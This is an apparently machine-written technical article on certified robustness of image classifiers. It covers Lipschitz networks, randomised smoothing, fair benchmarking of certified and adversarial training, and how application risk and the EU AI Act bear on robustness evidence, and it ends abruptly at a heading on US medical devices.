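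Multiplying the layers' constants can give a value far above the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Computing the exact constant of a whole network is NP-hard, as Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*. Luo and colleagues found that earlier papers had used a constant of 1 for the sigmoid and softmax functions, where the correct values are 1/4 and 1/2. This error did not invalidate any certificates, but it made them smaller than necessary.

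Developers therefore build the limit into the network. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves every distance and has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, as do stacks of such matrices. Brau and colleagues sort the construction methods into three groups. The first adds a penalty to the loss that pushes each matrix towards orthogonality, but the matrices usually end up only approximately orthogonal, which loosens the guarantee. The second passes unconstrained learned parameters through a formula whose result always has a constant of at most 1. The third changes the optimiser so that each training step goes from one orthogonal matrix to another.

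If training ignores the margins, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has valid certificates, but their radii are close to zero. Developers therefore use loss functions that penalise margins below a minimum. *LiST* (2026) points out that constraining the constant to 1 can make large margins hard to reach. The constraint also rules out the standard attention layer, the core of transformer models. Attention multiplies the input by weights computed from that input, so its rate of change has no upper limit. Researchers have proposed Lipschitz substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

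The largest Lipschitz networks so far come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*. They mix information between neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of the features one position sideways, up or down. This only rearranges numbers and so preserves distances. They trained models with up to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

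| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best earlier Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (about 0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 14.2% |

The two rows describe separately trained models. At the smaller radius, the gain over a network with 86 million parameters is only half a point, although that network also trained on synthetic images and the new one did not. At radius 1 the improvement is much larger, but only 1.3 points of it came from increasing the model from one billion to two billion parameters.

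### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing requires no knowledge of the network's structure. The noise that it adds to each copy of the input is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* sets out the standard procedure:

1. Run the network on a few noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run it on many new copies, typically n = 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
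3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the candidate's true share of the votes, which is the share that it would get from infinitely many copies. The bound is too high with a probability of at most α, typically 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, return the candidate with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) ≈ 1.96. If the classifier assigns 99,000 of the 100,000 copies to the candidate class, p is about 0.989 and Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.29. At σ = 0.25, the certified ℓ2 radius is then 0.57, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1.

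The formula follows from a worst case. An attacker who changes the input moves the cloud of noisy copies. Among all networks that give the candidate a share of p before the move, the most fragile has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the move, with all the other answers on the far side. For this network, moving the cloud by a distance r reduces the candidate's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Because such a network exists, nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

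The theorem holds for any network, but most networks perform poorly under heavy noise. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) show in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that certified accuracy drops sharply if the network has never been trained on noisy images. A popular alternative to such training is to put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser is usually a diffusion model, the kind also used to generate images from noise.

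#### The ceiling on the radius

The number of samples limits the radius, however robust the vote is. Suppose that all n copies vote for the same class. The lower confidence bound is then α^(1/n), because a class with that true share would win every one of n votes with probability exactly α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001:

- p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993
- Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ 3.81
- the radius is at most 3.81σ, or about 0.95 at σ = 0.25

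Increasing the number of noisy copies to a million would take ten times the computation but raise the largest radius that can be certified only to about 4.35σ. Adding more noise raises this limit in proportion to σ, but also hides details that the network uses to classify images. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unchanged images was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

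A radius of 0.95 allows a single pixel value to change by almost the full range from black to white. If an attacker instead spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, each value can move by only 0.95/√150,528 ≈ 0.0025, or about 0.6 of one grey level out of 255. Between these extremes, according to the 2019 paper, a radius of 1 would permit changing 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

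*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) used 10,000 copies, which puts the ceiling on the certified radius at about 3.2σ, or 1.6 when σ = 0.5. Its baseline has a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 34.8% at a radius of 1.5 and exactly zero at 2. The zero results from the sampling budget and is not evidence that the classifier fails at that distance.

Sun and colleagues avoid choosing between a small and a large σ for all images by using a second smoothed classifier to set the noise level for each one. They prove that the certificate stays valid if the chosen level is constant throughout the certified ball, and the second classifier's vote certifies that it is. On ImageNet, their tuned version reached 48.0% certified accuracy at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. The method covers a wider range of radii than the baseline with σ = 0.5, but the baseline had higher certified accuracy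 up to radius 1.5, including 52.4% at radius 1.

#### How failure probabilities add up

The failure probability α applies to each input separately. An evaluator who certifies 10,000 test images at α = 0.001 should expect up to ten false certificates. If each certificate independently had a 0.001 probability of being false, the chance of at least one false certificate would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. For the 500 ImageNet images in the 2019 experiments, it would be about 39%.

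These errors hardly affect the certified accuracy, since ten images out of 10,000 are a tenth of a percentage point, but they matter to anyone who claims that all of the certificates are valid. The evaluator can support that claim with the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual chances. For 99.9% confidence in all 10,000 certificates together, the evaluator sets α to 0.001/10,000 = 10⁻⁷ for each. With 100,000 copies, this lowers the ceiling only from 3.81σ to about 3.60σ.

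Hu and colleagues argue that even a failure rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing it takes significantly more noisy copies. The figures above suggest that the usual number of copies can achieve a much lower rate. Their other objection, that even the usual number requires too much computation, is harder to answer.

The same accounting applies within a single certificate. The standard formula combines all the other classes and can't certify anything if the winner has less than half the votes. A finer formula uses the shares of the winner and the runner-up, so it can certify a winner with 45% if no other class has more than 10%. But it needs bounds that hold for all the classes at once. Delattre and colleagues give a counterexample to earlier work that divided the risk α between only two classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the safe choice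 is α/1,000 per class. They reduce this penalty by grouping the unlikely classes before computing the bounds.

### The three methods side by side

| | Verifier | Lipschitz network | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest networks in the work above | 138 million parameters, but most far smaller | 2 billion parameters | About 860 million, denoiser and classifier together |
| Usual distance | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
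| Cost of a certificate | Seconds to many minutes, possibly without a result | One run of the network | 10,000 to 100,000 runs |
| Kind of guarantee | Proof for one input at a chosen radius | Proof of a radius for every input | Radius for the vote, false with probability at most α |
| Main demand on the network | Certified training, in practice | Special layers and large margins | Tolerance of noise |

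Both kinds of proof assume exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate.

On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1, smoothing has much higher certified accuracy, with 52.4% for the denoising baseline against 22.4% for the largest Lipschitz network. The comparison is not quite fair, because the smoothed system used large pretrained models while the Lipschitz network was trained only on ImageNet. Still, training data alone is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap, and smoothing has the advantage of working with whichever classifier is currently best.

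Smoothing adds computation each time the model is used. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports about 3 minutes per ImageNet image for plain smoothing and 25.6 minutes with a diffusion denoiser. A system that needs only a prediction, without a certificate, can use far fewer noisy copies of the input. In the 2019 experiments, a vote of 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also cause more abstentions by changing an input so that the vote is nearly tied, even if the change is within the certified radius.

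Lin and colleagues try to avoid the repeated runs by running the network once, approximating how noise would spread through it, and drawing the votes from that approximation. This was up to 494 times faster on small devices. Their confidence bound accounts for the random draws, but the certificate holds for the real vote only if the approximation also does not overstate the winner's share.

ℓ2 and ℓ∞ certificates are also poor substitutes for each other. Covering every ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image would take an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2, the distance from the centre of the ℓ∞ cube to its corners. With 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing could certify this radius only at a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. Conversely, an ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.008.

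## Comparing different defences under equal conditions

One defence can score higher than another because it works better, or because its developers used more training data, spent longer tuning settings such as the learning rate, or ran a stronger verifier. To isolate the effect of the defence, an evaluator needs networks with the same architecture, training data and training schedule, and similar tuning effort. The evaluator must then test them under the same threat model, using equally strong attacks or the same verifier and time limit.

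Published comparisons often don't test defences under equal conditions. Certified training takes a lot of computation, so developers tend to copy a rival method's score from an earlier paper. Mao and colleagues point out that the earlier paper may have used a different verifier and time limit. Developers also have little reason to tune a rival's method as carefully as their own.

### Retraining the older methods

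CTBench, a benchmark by Mao and colleagues, removes most of these differences. They used six certified training methods to retrain the same convolutional network, CNN7, with a common schedule and a systematic search for settings, and certified all the results with one verifier. They also corrected faults in earlier code for batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using averages over the current batch of images. Some programs had computed the averages from only part of the batch, and others had changed them between the attack and the rest of the loss calculation.

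The table compares plain interval training (IBP) with the best newer method in each setting. All figures are certified accuracies under ℓ∞ perturbations, in per cent. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Test set and radius | IBP, published | Best newer method, published | IBP, CTBench | Best newer method, CTBench | Lead before and after |
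|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95 | 98.39 | 98.26 | 98.52 | 0.44 → 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10 | 93.62 | 93.80 | 93.95 | 0.52 → 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85 | 63.24 | 55.99 | 64.41 | 10.39 → 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97 | 35.44 | 35.28 | 35.41 | 0.47 → 0.13 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87 | 26.09 | 19.82 | 27.73 | 8.22 → 7.91 |

On MNIST at radius 0.3, the retrained IBP network beats every published result for the newer methods, so better tuning of the old method improved results more than the newer methods had appeared to. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, the newer methods keep most of their lead over IBP.

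The remaining lead of 0.15 percentage points on MNIST is 15 images out of 10,000, which could easily be chance. All six networks have a certificate for 9,180 images and none has one for 452, so they differ on 368. By the full counts, two of the networks disagree on about 163 images on average. If a coin toss decided each disagreement, one or the other would lead by at least 15 images about a quarter of the time.

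If one network's certified accuracy is higher than another's accuracy under attack, the first is definitely more robust on that test set. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best newer method, MTL-IBP, has a certified accuracy of 64.41%, while the IBP network's accuracy under attack is 56.10%, so MTL-IBP is more robust. On MNIST at 0.3, the true robust accuracy is between 93.80% and 94.30% for IBP and between 93.95% and 94.66% for TAPS, the best newer method there. These intervals overlap, so the figures don't show which network is more robust, even on this test set.

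### One score or a whole trade-off

Certified training trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and developers can choose how much to give up. The original MTL-IBP paper reported 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while CTBench reported 78.82% and 64.41% for the same method, so neither result is better on both measures. CTBench tuned only for certified accuracy, which helps explain its lower clean accuracy.

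Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that evaluators should compare the whole trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. For each method they ran an automated search with 300 training runs per test set and radius, and kept the Pareto front, the networks that no other network from the same search beats on both scores. Nearly all earlier results, including CTBench's, were worse on both scores than some network on the new fronts. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, for example, the older method CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy over the best published results.

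The ranking depends on whether a user prefers clean or certified accuracy. At the two smaller radii, SABR was generally best for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At 8/255, each of the four methods in the main comparison gave some of the best trade-offs, and plain IBP was among the best for users who prefer clean accuracy. If a paper reports only one network per method, the choice of networks can therefore determine which of two methods looks better.

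Both CTBench and the main experiments of Kaulen and colleagues used the test set for tuning, a common flaw in this field. If a developer tries hundreds of settings and keeps those that score best on the test images, some of the gain is luck with those images. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, every front was lower on the test set. Tuning all methods equally makes the comparison fairer, but it does not correct the inflated scores.

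### The verifier and its time limit

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. In the main track of the 2026 verification competition, the tools α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each took part in 24 benchmarks with the same networks and time limits. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and PyRAT proved 1,586. If an evaluator tested one defence with α,β-CROWN and another with PyRAT, the difference between the tools would look like a difference between the defences.

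Even the strongest tool leaves many inputs undecided. One of the competition's benchmarks, Challenging Certified Training, comes from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. "Wide" networks have more units per layer.

| Test set and radius | Network | Clean | Certified | Undecided | Certified plus undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
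| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

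The last column gives the highest robust accuracy each network could have. At 2/255 the standard network has almost 6 points more certified accuracy, but the verifier left more than 14% of the wide network's inputs undecided, so the wide network may be more robust. The intervals also overlap in the other two pairs, so a faster verifier could reverse any of the three rankings.

A short time limit can be enough to rank networks by certified accuracy, though, provided it is the same for all of them. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds and got the same fronts on CIFAR-10, while the verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. On Tiny ImageNet they needed 250 seconds. But this test doesn't show what would happen to inputs that remain undecided at both limits, and the wide network at 2/255 has many of those.

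### Adversarial training against certified training

CTBench also includes two forms of adversarial training on the same network: standard PGD and the newer EDAC. Ordinary training gives this network 91.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Under attack, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Under attack, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | ≈0 | 78.71% | 35.93% | ≈0 |
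| EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | ≈0 | 78.95% | 42.48% | ≈0 |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

At 2/255, PGD training is 4.7 points ahead of MTL-IBP under attack and almost 10 points ahead in clean accuracy. MTL-IBP is ahead in certified accuracy, but PGD training's "≈0" does not show weakness, because it rests on only ten images, none of which the verifier could certify in time. Even if those images were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible with a certified accuracy of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. Testing all 10,000 images at up to 1,000 seconds each could take 116 days of computing.

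The attack scores are also biased, probably in favour of adversarial training. Mao and colleagues estimated how many neurons switch on or off as the input moves around its perturbation set. Certified training leaves fewer of these neurons than adversarial training, with IBP leaving about a third as many as EDAC on MNIST at radius 0.1. Fewer switches make the loss smoother, so a gradient attack is more likely to find the worst point. The attacks also differed, with AutoAttack used on the adversarially trained networks and PGD combined with the verifier's search used on the others. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore likely to be closer to the true value for MTL-IBP than for PGD training, but nobody knows whether the difference is large enough to cancel PGD training's lead of 4.7 points.

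In one setting, MNIST at radius 0.3, the evidence is conclusive that the TAPS network is more robust than the PGD network on the test images. Its certified accuracy of 93.95% is just above the PGD network's 93.83% under attack, and no new attack can reverse that order. EDAC's accuracy under attack is 95.02%, which leaves open whether it is more robust than TAPS. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, how well MTL-IBP performs also depends on which defence it is compared with, since under attack it is level with PGD training but more than 6 points behind EDAC.

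#### An earlier and harsher verdict

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, concluded that certified training usually produces less accurate and less robust networks than adversarial training does. They compared adversarial training with four certified methods: IBP, a faster version of IBP, CROWN-IBP, and COAP, which uses tighter bounds. They trained networks on three image sets against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, and attacked all of them with an extended version of AutoAttack. The gaps below are the largest they reported between adversarial training and the best certified method.

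| Test set | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius | Gap in clean accuracy | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.75 | up to 2 points | 6 points (ℓ2 only) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 36/255 | up to 25 points | up to 15 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 5/255 | up to 35 points | up to 20 points |

The exception was MNIST under ℓ∞, where the best certified method was more robust than adversarial training. An earlier workshop paper by the group, *Certified Defences Hurt Generalisation* (2022), also reported worse fairness.

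CTBench suggests that this verdict holds for the methods tested but not for newer ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CTBench's IBP network is 16 points behind PGD training under attack and 21 points behind in clean accuracy, similar to the gaps in the 2023 study. MTL-IBP narrows these gaps to about 5 and 10 points. The earlier comparison included neither MTL-IBP nor SABR. CTBench also reverses the exception on MNIST at radius 0.1, where PGD training reaches 98.97% accuracy under attack and the best certified method reaches 98.58%.

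The 2023 study did not equalise training either. De Bartolomeis and colleagues used the settings each method's developers recommended, so on CIFAR-10, COAP trained for 60 passes through the data, adversarial training for 150 and IBP for 2,000. Each method therefore had a schedule that suited it, but differences in tuning effort remained.

Their study still helps show when the gap is large. In one experiment, a network had to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. The gap between COAP and adversarial training widened when they increased the radius of the perturbation set, moved the spheres closer together, or allowed changes in directions closer to the shortest path between the classes. Each change also increased the number of unstable neurons, whose inputs can be positive or negative within the perturbation set. Convex relaxations are loosest at these neurons, which would explain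 the pattern, but the team could not vary the number of unstable neurons independently to confirm this. They also found that tighter bounds gave better networks under ℓ2, unlike under ℓ∞, where the loose bounds of IBP often give the best results.

Results also depend on what a defence is tuned for. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tuned a recent certified training method for accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy. In some settings, the method then matched adversarial training that uses many-step attacks. It also prevented a known failure of training on one-step attacks, in which a network suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks.

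### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Papers on defences usually report the defended model's clean accuracy but not what a similar model would achieve without the defence. Bunzel's benchmark VanillaBench supplies the missing figures for 186 models on RobustBench.

| Test set and radius | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Against best ordinary model | Against same or related architecture | Exact matches only |
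|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The comparison with the best ordinary model matters to a buyer who could use that model instead. It overstates the accuracy loss caused by the defence itself, because many defended models have weaker architectures. The matched comparison is closer to that loss, but 94 of the 184 matches use a related network because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary version of the exact one. On CIFAR-100 only ten matches are exact, and the average loss on those is 3.5 points smaller.

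Even the exact matches differ in training. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ category used additional training data, which can hide part of the loss in accuracy, and the accuracies of the ordinary models come from publications that used various training recipes. Bunzel recommends evaluating ordinary and defended models under one protocol. CTBench does this for CNN7 and finds that certified training lowers clean accuracy much more than adversarial training does. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points and MTL-IBP by 12.5. At 8/255, the losses are 12.6 and 37.0 points.

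### Average certified radius

Randomised smoothing computes a separate radius for each input, and many developers summarise these in a single number, the average certified radius, which counts a misclassified input as zero. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from leading conferences and found ten that customised their models and claimed the best results. Seven of the ten based the claim on this average without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

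They prove that a useless classifier can have an average as high as one likes:

1. Take a classifier that ignores the picture and always answers with the most common class. It is right on some share q of the inputs.
2. Noise never changes its answer, so all N noisy copies vote alike and the certified radius is at its ceiling, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).
3. Averaged over all inputs, with zeros for the wrong answers, this gives q · σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).
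4. As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and Φ⁻¹ of it grows without limit, so a large enough N takes the average above any chosen number.

Every certificate in this proof is valid. The average rewards the classifier for being constant.

The number of noisy copies can also decide which of two classifiers looks better. Suppose the inputs are split evenly between two classes, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The constant classifier is right on half the inputs. A second classifier is right on all of them, with 90% of the votes going to the correct class each time.

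| Noisy copies | Average radius, constant classifier | Average radius, second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Above 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher average. With the usual 100,000 copies, its average is about 1.9, while the second classifier's cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

Real training methods exploit the same weakness to a lesser degree. At σ = 1, raising the vote share on an easy input from 99% to 99.9% adds as much radius as raising it on a hard input from 0 to 76%. Sun and colleagues therefore built a training method that discards hard images and concentrates on easy ones, and it achieved the highest average certified radius yet on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.5, it increased the average from 0.562, for plain training with noise, to 0.760. Certified accuracy did improve at large radii, rising from 23.7%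 to 38.9% at radius 1, but it fell at small ones, from 68.7% to 59.3% at radius zero, and the average does not show that loss.

If everyone uses the same number of copies and the same α, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, with σ chosen separately for each. They recommend reporting the distribution of vote shares over the test inputs, estimated from many copies, when these settings vary. One model is then better than another if, for every threshold between 50% and 100%, more of its inputs have a correct vote share above the threshold. In the two-class example, neither classifier is better by this standard, because the second has more inputs above any threshold below 90% and the constant one has more above any higher threshold. Users can see this difference in the distribution but not in the average.

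### Comparing an ℓ2 certificate with an ℓ∞ attack

The three-pixel model from the earlier sections is robust to a radius of 0.04 under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞. At that radius, its certified accuracy under ℓ2 on a test set of such pictures would be 100%, its accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack would be 0%, and both figures would be correct.

To compare ℓ2 certified accuracy with the score from an ℓ∞ attack, the evaluator needs an ℓ2 ball that contains the whole ℓ∞ cube, which takes a radius of ε√n for an input with n values. If both results are for the same model, the certified accuracy at ε√n is a lower bound on true robust accuracy at the ℓ∞ radius ε, and the attack score is an upper bound. In the three-pixel example, the required radius is 0.04 × √3 ≈ 0.069, which is more than the largest certifiable radius, 0.058, so the two results don't contradict each other.

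The same conversion allows a rough comparison between smoothing and certified training on CIFAR-10, where √n is about 55. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 becomes an ℓ2 radius of 0.43. The smoothing method of Sun and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 69.1% at radius 0.25 and 59.3% at 0.5, so its accuracy at 0.43 lies between these figures, as does CTBench's 64.41% for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, the converted radius is 1.74, and smoothing reaches only about 23%, compared with 35.41% for MTL-IBP. The networks and training differ, and the smoothing certificates have a small chance of error. The conversion also puts smoothing at a disadvantage because the ℓ2 ball contains many changes outside the ℓ∞ cube, so the smoothed classifier may resist ℓ∞ changes better than its certificates can show.

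The conversion stops being useful for larger images. RobustBench's ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 for ImageNet becomes an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, well above smoothing's usual ceiling of 3.81 at σ = 1, so the converted certified accuracy would be zero for every classifier. Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 gives guaranteed radii far below the 0.5 that is standard for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10.

In such cases, an evaluator cannot compare the certificates fairly, but can still attack both models under both distances, using the smoothed model's full vote, and report the four scores separately. If one model does better under ℓ2 and the other under ℓ∞, the choice depends on which changes an attacker can make in the intended use.

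## What makes an application critical

Papers on adversarial robustness often justify a defence by calling medicine, driving or finance "safety-critical" or "high-stakes". These labels run together four separate questions:

1. How much harm does a wrong answer cause?
2. Does anyone gain by causing it?
3. Does the law demand evidence that the system is robust?
4. Can anyone write down the relevant changes precisely enough to prove something about them?

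The first two determine how much a defence is worth, and the fourth determines what kind of evidence is possible. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Application | Harm from an error | Gain from causing one | Legal demand for evidence | Changes can be written down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic imaging | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Driving perception | High | Low | Medium | Low |
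| Aircraft collision avoidance | High | Low | High | High |
| Credit scoring | Medium | High | High in the EU, low in the US | Medium |
| Fraud detection | Low per payment | High | Low | Low |

No application rates high on all four. Collision avoidance is the easiest to prove things about but attracts few attackers. Fraud detection faces attackers every day but has neither a strong legal duty nor a clear perturbation set.

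### Harm and motive

The harm depends partly on whether anyone can still catch the error. In August, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper would rate a device's risk by how independently the device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Both factors matter in diagnostic imaging, where a missed tumour can be fatal. A radiologist who also reads the scan may notice the tumour, but nobody will if a program clears normal scans without a second reader.

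A car's perception system leaves less time for correction. It processes many frames per second, so a mistake in one frame often does no damage, but an altered road sign can cause a mistake in every frame. Aircraft collision avoidance is used after other measures have failed to keep two aircraft apart, and an error can kill everyone on board both. In lending, a wrong approval costs the lender at most the loan, and a wrong refusal can keep someone from buying a home. A missed card fraud usually costs less, but a fraudster who finds a gap will use it until the bank closes it.

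Attackers have the strongest motive in finance. Loan applicants gain from a better score, and fraudsters gain from every fraudulent payment the detector misses. Both supply the model's input themselves, so they don't have to break into anything. In diagnostic imaging, a clinic could bill for unnecessary treatment, or a patient could claim insurance for an illness they don't have. An outsider would first need access to the hospital's files, and could then replace the whole scan or edit the written report, which no certificate prevents. Attacks on cars and aircraft bring little money, so the main motive is sabotage.

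Robustness matters even when nobody is trying to cause errors, because sensor noise and other accidents can still cause them. In that case, true robust accuracy is a pessimistic measure, because accidental noise rarely hits the worst points in a perturbation set.

### Which changes can be written down

Collision avoidance suits formal proof because the networks that researchers usually verify take only a handful of numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and both speeds. Suppose two aircraft at the same height are flying straight at each other, 3,000 to 4,000 metres apart, each at 125 to 150 metres per second. They will collide in 10 to 16 seconds, so the right output is always some manoeuvre. An engineer can give a verifier this property to prove:

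for every distance in [3000, 4000] and both speeds in [125, 150]: output ≠ "no conflict"

Such a proof establishes more than a certificate for one test input, because it rules out a known error throughout a region, including in situations that no test set contains.

Nobody can write the equivalent property for driving, because no formula defines which pictures contain a pedestrian. Engineers can define some changes, such as a shift in brightness or a sticker of limited size, but rain, dirt on the lens and low sun are much harder to define. Medical imaging is somewhat easier because the conditions are more controlled. Small pixel changes and some kinds of scanner noise can be described mathematically, although the difference between two hospitals' scanners and procedures usually cannot.

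Credit data has clear units and ranges, but the fields depend on each other. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and annual debt payments of $20,000 has a debt-to-income ratio of 0.40. If the applicant claims an income of $55,000, the ratio falls to 0.36. A perturbation set that lets each field vary independently also includes the higher income with the old ratio, which is inconsistent with the debt payments. A certificate over that set is valid but covers more than it needs to, and an adversarial example from the set may be an application that nobody could submit. The developer also has to decide how far applicants can falsify each field, which depends on people and paperwork and can't be determined mathematically.

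The idea that an attacker makes only a small change to an input fits fraud detection worst, because the fraudster often has no original transaction to stay close to. Someone with a stolen card can choose the amount, the time and the shop, or split one payment into ten. The main limit is that the fraud must still make money, which the distance between two rows of a table doesn't measure.

### What the rules require

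None of the main laws, standards and guidance documents for these five applications requires a mathematical certificate. They rely mostly on test results, documented development and monitoring after release.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, explicitly covers adversarial examples. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page has separate requirements for accidents and attacks. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which providers may achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to exploit their vulnerabilities. The measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, adversarial examples and other attacks specific to AI.

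The article sets no radius, distance or minimum score. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets a provider argue that adversarial examples are not a realistic threat to its product. Either a certificate or the results of an attack could support a claim of compliance. Paragraph 2 leaves the measurement methods to future work that the Commission must encourage. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) identified shortcomings in these provisions and tried to match the legal terms to those of machine-learning research, so that standards bodies have something to measure.

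These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives a start date of 2 August 2028.

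Annex III of the Act lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but excludes those that detect financial fraud. Article 15 therefore does not cover fraud detection, the application with the most persistent attackers. The exclusion makes more sense because the list is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, not to identify systems likely to be attacked. Providers of credit scoring systems may assess their own compliance, whereas most diagnostic software needs an outside assessor.

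Paul, Weiss also list vehicles under the 2028 date, but Article 15 does not directly bind makers of cars or aircraft. Under Article 2 of the Act, they follow the rules of their own sectors, and the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes those rules.

#### Medical devices in the United States

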